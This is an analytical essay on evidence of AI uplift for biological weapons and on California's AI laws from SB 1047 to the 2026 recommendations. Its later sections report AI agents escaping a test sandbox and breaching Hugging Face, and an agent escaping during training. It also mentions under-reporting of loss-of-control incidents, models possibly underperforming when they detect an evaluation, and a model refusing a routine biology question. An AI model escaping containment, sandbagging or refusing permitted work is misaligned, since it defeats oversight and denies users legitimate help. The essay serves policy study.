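Two studies in January 2024 added the missing comparison. The research organisation RAND had 12 teams of three people plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Experts judged how likely the plans were to work. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model scored slightly lower and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models sometimes refused to answer, which may have hidden some of what they could do.

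OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists used a research version that would answer dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' scores by 0.25 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant.

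These results are weak evidence that AI added little, although many people interpreted them that way. The studies were small. With about 25 biologists in each group, OpenAI could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Both studies also judged written work, so even a clear gain would not have shown that anyone could carry out a plan.

### Models that outscore virologists

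In April 2025 SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. It tests the kind of knowledge that sceptics thought people could learn only from experience. Three dozen experts averaged 22% on questions from their own fields, partly because each question contains several statements and a person has to identify all the correct ones. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts, and the latest models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

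The test is strong evidence that models have relevant knowledge. It also removed an easy way to rule out danger. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial explains that companies could once point to models doing worse than experts on such tests, but models now beat experts on most of them.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use this knowledge. They gave 57 people questions and computer tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had several leading models from 2025. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

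On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI. Their score with AI was higher than the experts' score, but that comparison needs some caution because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The difference between the two novice scores is much better evidence of marginal risk than anything from 2024, because it was large and appeared in seven of the eight sets.

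In the remaining set, everyone received the research paper most relevant to the task, and AI gave no advantage. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI mainly helps people find the right source, and that giving them the source removed this benefit. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this explanation is uncertain.

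### A trial in a laboratory

The largest hands-on study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters against dangerous biology questions were off. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer.

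Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. A larger share of the people with AI completed the easiest core task (69%, compared with 55%), and they also got further through almost every stage of the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Parry, Williams and others at the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that most of them expected AI to help much more than it did:

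| | Success with the internet alone | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. There were only 17 of them, but the result is still a reason for legislators to be cautious about relying on expert judgement when no experiments have been done.

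The result does not show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

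Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A government can reasonably conclude that models from mid-2025 did not make novices several times more successful at this kind of work, but not that the models made no difference.

The trial was easier than a real plot in some ways and harder in others. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts. But they had only four hours a day for eight weeks, and many used the models poorly. 40% never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong, for example. A determined group might spend more time and learn to use AI better.

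The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had one representative on the board that authorised its publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance, which made it harder to choose a more convenient one afterwards.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

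The trial seemed to confirm that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing rather than reading. If so, better chatbots might not change the result much.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a less comforting explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks. By the original count, 56 people with AI had chosen suitable materials but only 12 (21%) finished the task, so poor laboratory skills looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 out of 29 is a success rate of 41%.

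Many of the others had followed bad advice on a question that needed no laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. They admit that people with the wrong plan might have failed in the laboratory even with the right one. The 29 may also have been more careful than the rest, which would make 41% too high for novices in general. Still, this is good evidence that the trial partly measured the accuracy of mid-2025 models, which has since changed.

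Other SecureBio researchers go further. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on attackers' inexperience for protection.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, makes the best case for calm. Building a weapon takes many steps in sequence, all of which must succeed. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the plan has less than a 1% chance. Olvera concludes that the odds will stay extremely low even with help on some steps.

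The same arithmetic shows why others worry. Suppose AI raised the chance of success to 90% for three of the seven steps and did nothing for the other four. The plan would still probably fail, but its overall chance of success would rise nearly sixfold, from about 0.8% to 4.6%. Whether that matters depends on how many people try, and on how many would die if one of them succeeded.

### Whether anyone would use it

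No experiment can show how many people would try to start a pandemic. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

There are exceptions, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. In July 2026 University of Cambridge researchers reported that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools to design explosives, among other purposes, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This is evidence that violent groups will use AI for weapons, but not that they want biological ones, which are harder to make and could kill their own supporters.

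AI agents might also pursue a biological weapons project themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an agent has started one.

To connect the laboratory trial to the risk of a disaster, Parry and colleagues asked the same forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

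They also asked forecasters to consider a more alarming trial result, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate in that case was 0.7%. So most forecasters thought laboratory skill mattered, but that even a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would multiply the danger by much less than five. These estimates share the weaknesses of other forecasts of unprecedented disasters. But asking people in advance how a result would change their minds makes it harder for them to explain the result away later. Legislators could ask witnesses the same question.

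### The safeguards decision of May 2025

Anthropic had to make a decision before the laboratory trial began. In its own tests of Claude Opus 4, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts scored the plans. Participants with the model averaged 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

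On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released the model with stricter protections, including filters that block dangerous questions about biology and better security against theft. It added these protections because it could no longer rule out that they were needed, and OpenAI and Google acted for the same reason that year.

Three months later, the laboratory trial, in which some participants used Opus 4 itself, ended without showing a clear benefit from AI. Anthropic's decision still looks sound, because the trial did not rule out a moderate effect, the filters were a fairly small burden, and the company could loosen them. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that later models would need the filters more.

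The METR post explains why a company cannot wait for better evidence before acting. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models appeared during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. The post recommends running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are reliable. It also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because safeguards take months to develop.

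Later results are also inconclusive. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the evidence of biological uplift as "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". The developer of one model released in 2026 found it "less clear" that the model was below a higher danger threshold. In a trial of another model, no plan was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed. A model may also underperform if it detects that it is in an uplift trial, so a low score could understate its abilities.

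Safeguards also have drawbacks, many of which fall on biologists. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher put a routine question about preparing clinical samples to six models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other five answered, and an expert scored the best answers from two open models at 85%. The test shows how a filter can send legitimate users to models with weaker protections, though one question cannot establish how often this happens. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have schemes that give vetted users more access.

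It is less certain how well the safeguards stop anyone else. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. That is worrying, but only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the protections Anthropic added in May 2025 work.

### Open models and a moving baseline

METR acknowledges in its post that its plan for periodic trials does not work when a release is irreversible, as with an open model. The standard of evidence for open models is therefore especially important.

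In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the U.S. Commerce Department, concluded that it had too little evidence either to recommend restricting AI models with publicly available weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. This was a fair reading of the studies at the time, which had compared AI with the internet and found no clear sign that AI gave more help with biological weapons.

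OpenAI has since used marginal risk in a different way. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained one to be as dangerous in biology as it could, and judged the result at most slightly more capable than existing open models. This test is a better way to assess an open model than measuring how often it refuses harmful requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, the company's first open model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but users could retrain it to refuse less, as Esvelt's group did with Llama 2.

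Comparing each new open model only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative increase in risk, because the baseline rises with every release. Suppose five successive models each make a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each developer could truthfully call the marginal risk small, yet together the five models would raise the chance of success by 61%. The comparison does make sense for a single release, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already available.

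A regulator could avoid this by using two baselines. It could compare each new model with existing ones to decide whether to block that model. It could also compare the new model with the internet alone to decide whether open models as a group justify more protection elsewhere, such as checks on people who order dangerous materials.

### What governments have done with the evidence

Governments have mostly required companies to assess the risk rather than forbidding them to take it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers of the most advanced ones should assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, regardless of what trials have found. California's SB 53 counts expert-level help with such weapons as a catastrophic risk. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had advised the state in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to count modelling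 and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened.

Other measures make an attack harder whether or not the attacker uses AI. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science headline carried by Homeland Security News Wire. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The companies' money is welcome, but it gives them a stake in an institution that may have to judge their products.

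The existing evidence is strong enough for all of these measures. A government doesn't need to know whether AI makes a novice 1.4 or 2.6 times as likely to succeed before it checks who is buying dangerous DNA. A ban on capable open models would need much stronger evidence. The most useful new evidence would come from a larger laboratory trial with current models, run long enough for more novices to finish. It should also include people with some training in biology, who may need less help than novices to become dangerous.

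## What moved the law in California, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one AI safety bill, signed a milder one, and then promoted proposals stricter in some ways than the bill he had vetoed. He said in his veto message that such laws should follow the evidence, and he appointed experts to gather it. California is therefore a good case for studying how far evidence influences legislation.

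### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, and three sponsored this one: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth group. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

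According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut a model down completely before training it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an outside auditor would have checked their compliance. If a model caused death, injury or damage to property, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

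Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Both houses passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Newsom gave three main reasons for his veto. A law that covered only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The bill also applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks, and was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

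Only the third reason is about evidence. The first is hard to reconcile with the law Newsom signed a year later, which also covers only very large models and exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry. Nobody outside Newsom's office can be sure which consideration mattered most to him.

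### The experts' report

After the veto, Newsom asked three people to study how the state should handle frontier models. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who was running the Carnegie Endowment. Rishi Bommasani and Carnegie's Scott Singer were the lead writers of the group's report. Li, Bommasani and three of the senior advisers had signed the 2024 statement calling for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy.

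The group released a draft in March 2025. Its reviewers included Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Narayanan, who had signed the 2024 statement. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that the draft was earning praise. The group sought feedback from more than 60 experts, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The group published the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

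The final version included evidence only weeks old. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the draft. They cited o3's virology score, the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Much of this came from developers' own reports, which California did not then require them to publish, so the evidence Newsom had asked for depended heavily on the companies he was deciding whether to regulate.

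Bommasani and colleagues rejected the view, which a reader might have taken from the veto message, that the state should wait for documented harm. They also counted predictions as evidence if these rested on sound methods, such as simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past cases. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage.

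Bommasani and colleagues' main historical cases were the internet, tobacco and energy. The internet's early designers made technical choices that persisted after risks had emerged, so safety is worth considering at the start. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and the energy industry's internal documents described the risks of climate change. The group concluded that governments should use companies' expertise but have outsiders check the companies' claims. Shorter cases on pesticides, building codes and seat belts described rules that supported both innovation and public trust.

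The nuclear comparison is weaker than it sounds, because physicists can calculate what a bomb will do and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The choice of historical examples also favours regulation. The 1976 swine flu vaccinations would have been just as relevant and would have supported more caution about regulating. But the broader definition of evidence is sensible, since a state that counted only observed harm as evidence might learn about the worst risks too late.

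Some people thought the study itself was a way to stall. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) compare Newsom's decision to commission it with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They also complain that the report, which Harris had reviewed in draft, left out liability, meaning the ability of people harmed by AI to hold its developers responsible in court.

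The complaint about delay is only partly fair. Newsom signed a new law exactly a year after the veto, which is fast for an unfamiliar subject. But that law created no new liability for harm caused by AI, so Stein and Harris were right to expect little progress on that issue.

### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

The report did not argue for or against any bill, but Wiener used it to write SB 53, which is mostly process regulation. The table compares the report's main recommendations with the law Newsom signed in September 2025.

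| What the report recommended | What SB 53 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on marginal risk | Does not count dangerous information that people could easily find elsewhere | Adopted |
| Make developers disclose risks and safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework and risk summaries; smaller ones publish basic facts | Mostly adopted |
| Combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Does both, but most categories require actual harm | Narrowed |
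| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers as well as crimes | Covers catastrophic dangers, but only for employees who work on such risks | Narrowed |
| Let officials update thresholds | A state department suggests changes each year, and the legislature decides | Narrowed |
| Strengthen outside evaluation and protect evaluators legally | Developers say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any | Mostly dropped |
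| Avoid thresholds based on the size of a company | Applies the main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Rejected |

The audit requirement is the clearest example of what happened to the experts' advice. In the summer of 2025, Wiener amended the bill to require annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. According to an analysis from that time by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendment implemented the report's recommendation on third-party assessment. The requirement was removed from the bill by September.

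The committee's September analysis lists the removal of audits among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covered. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, instead of making the assessments public.

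Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so the bill would not protect an outside tester who reported a danger. Winshell (2025) also reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

None of these changes followed from new evidence that AI was safer. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, still objected that the law would make developers spend time on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs) reports that legislators negotiated with the governor's office as well as with companies, so industry was probably not the only source of pressure.

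Both sides of the debate over SB 53 used the report. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it put the report's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two tech industry associations quoted the report against the bill, accurately citing its warning that small companies can also build risky models. But legislators had a reason to spare small companies, which could less easily afford the paperwork. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had fought SB 1047, said SB 53 included thoughtful provisions for start-ups, though it disliked other parts.

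Li had campaigned against SB 1047, yet supporters of the bill were willing to use her group's report. Perhaps its warnings were more persuasive because a known opponent of the earlier bill had endorsed them. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar later welcomed SB 53, saying in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

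Newsom was less enthusiastic elsewhere, saying the bill "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group mainly objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own frameworks, and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

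### The first year of SB 53

When Newsom signed SB 53, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented it as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first year was disappointing by that standard.

The public can read developers' safety frameworks and their reports on new models, but not the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027, and it will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names. So after eleven months, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported.

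Officials also judged that the year's most important incident, the Hugging Face breach, fell below the law's reporting threshold. The public learned about it because Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later.

An ordinary investigation seems to have uncovered more incidents than OpenAI had made public. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, alleging public nuisance and violations of the state's unfair competition law. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. No court has tested these allegations, and most of the incidents may have been minor.

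*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie study of SB 53, is mainly a guide to implementing the law and does not measure whether it has made developers safer. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to get enough information about serious incidents, build up independent evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also note that several risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, including models that find unknown software flaws and enter other organisations' databases. These discoveries strengthen the case for a reporting law, although SB 53 contributed little to them.

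Several people who wrote the study helped create the policy it assesses. Singer was a lead writer of both reports. Cuéllar co-led the first, contributed to the second, and now works at Anthropic. Another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Their experience is valuable, but a separate group should judge whether the law works.

Anthropic gave a different reason for supporting SB 53, arguing that without legal duties, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures. The law may have prevented some of this, but nobody can know what companies would have stopped publishing without it. The law still lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

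### What escaped, and what people thought it meant

OpenAI's agents escaped during a test called ExploitGym, in which the company had asked them to pursue "advanced exploitation", according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Hugging Face's investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and found that the agents had been active inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with this test or a similar one.

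People drew different lessons from the breach. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on an assigned task, and that few understood the limits of sandboxes. If she is right, the most obvious remedy is better computer security. Those who see the breach as an early loss of control have more reason to want the state to have the power to shut models down.

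Governor Newsom asked for rules on reporting "loss-of-control incidents", while Attorney General Bonta, who sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, dismissed talk of science fiction. He called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that put growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit singled it out.

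The complaint describes a second episode that is more directly relevant to shutdown rules. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

### The state returns to stricter rules

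In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent assessments, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that under SB 813 a state commission would write a minimum standard for compliance with the law and a higher one for safety. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, so the Hugging Face breach did not inspire the bills, though it may have helped them pass.

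The laws did not settle whether developers of the most powerful models would have to let in outside evaluators. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations on this by mid-November. He also asked how to require a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency. CalMatters noted that some of these measures had been in SB 1047.

By then, OpenAI had become more favourable to regulation than it was in 2024. It had opposed SB 1047 and raised concerns about SB 53, although it welcomed SB 53 after it was signed as something that could fit with federal rules. After the breach, Altman supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the heads of leading AI companies promised to let independent auditors evaluate their models. In response to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesperson said it wanted to advance "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". But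 common standards would also bind OpenAI's rivals, and the lawsuit gave the company good reason to sound cooperative.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. The four outside experts who had advised the agencies included Alondra Nelson, another signatory of the 2024 statement. The table compares the recommendations with the two earlier bills.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
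|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | State guidance; no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Companies write their own | The state sets a minimum |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required | Required from training to deployment |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No specific duty | Developers must show they can, and the state can order it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
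| AI that designs its successors | No specific rule | No specific rule | The state can limit it |

The recommendations also address some weaknesses that the 2025 amendments created. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

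None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto them.

### Evidence, incidents and interests

Expert evidence clearly influenced the form of SB 53. Its exemption for easily available information and its combination of mandatory and voluntary incident reporting closely follow the report. But SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protection and the publication of redacted safety records. The report may have mattered most because it gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a smaller version of a bill he had rejected.

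Evidence had much less influence on how strict the law was. Legislators dropped audits from the bill between June and September 2025, although no new evidence showed that audits were unnecessary. Company interests explain this change better, and the committee's own account of the amendments supports that view. But they do not explain why California passed a law at all, since business groups remained opposed. Anthropic's support probably helped, as did the fact that the law mostly required what the largest developers already did, so complying would cost them little.

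The incidents best explain the change in 2026. Proposals for audits and shutdown powers had existed since 2024, and Newsom took them up again within two months of OpenAI's disclosure. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the head of the state's Government Operations Agency said "recent events" had made the need for more oversight clear. This fits the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 argument that proposals often go unadopted for years until a visible problem coincides with a favourable political moment.

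The breach was much stronger evidence of a danger than of which remedies would work. The September episode, if it happened as alleged, supports requiring developers to be able to stop a training run quickly. Neither episode shows that an annual audit would have found the problem in time.

Without advocates, there might have been no bill for the experts' report to influence, and no list of rejected measures to revive after the breach. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both. Their role is easy to underrate because their position hardly changed, so their efforts cannot explain why Newsom rejected one bill and signed the other. Scientists also campaigned for SB 53. In Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, said AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. No one has shown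 that such endorsements changed a vote, and the state senate had already passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to none.

Electoral politics gave Newsom a further reason to act in 2026. He is widely expected to run for president in 2028, and both his September order and his November announcement contrasted California with Donald Trump's failure to regulate AI. Stricter rules were also popular. In a spring 2026 Carnegie survey, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The survey predated the Hugging Face breach, so public support alone does not explain why Newsom waited until September. His recommendations may also have carried little political risk for him, because his successor will have to deal with the companies'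 objections.

### What a single state can show

California's experience can disprove some general claims about how AI laws pass. SB 53 passed before any AI agent had publicly broken into another company, so a state can adopt a transparency law without such an incident. The removal of audits shows that an expert recommendation can fail even when the governor who asked for it signs the resulting law. It is harder to tell how much the breach and the governor's interest in the presidency affected events in 2026, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

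Comparisons with other governments help a little in explaining what moved California's law. Congress had the same evidence about the breach and has passed no binding law, so the breach alone was not enough to produce one. Illinois enacted a law with mandatory audits in July 2026, the same month the breach became public. If its legislators voted for the audits before they heard about the breach, a state can adopt audits without such an incident. California is also unusual because many of the leading developers are based there, which gives the state more power over them and gives them more reason to lobby it.

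If companies lobby against mandatory audits again in the California legislature's next session, and no new incident has alarmed the public, what happens to the audits will be better evidence of whether the breach changed legislators' minds or only their priorities for a few months.
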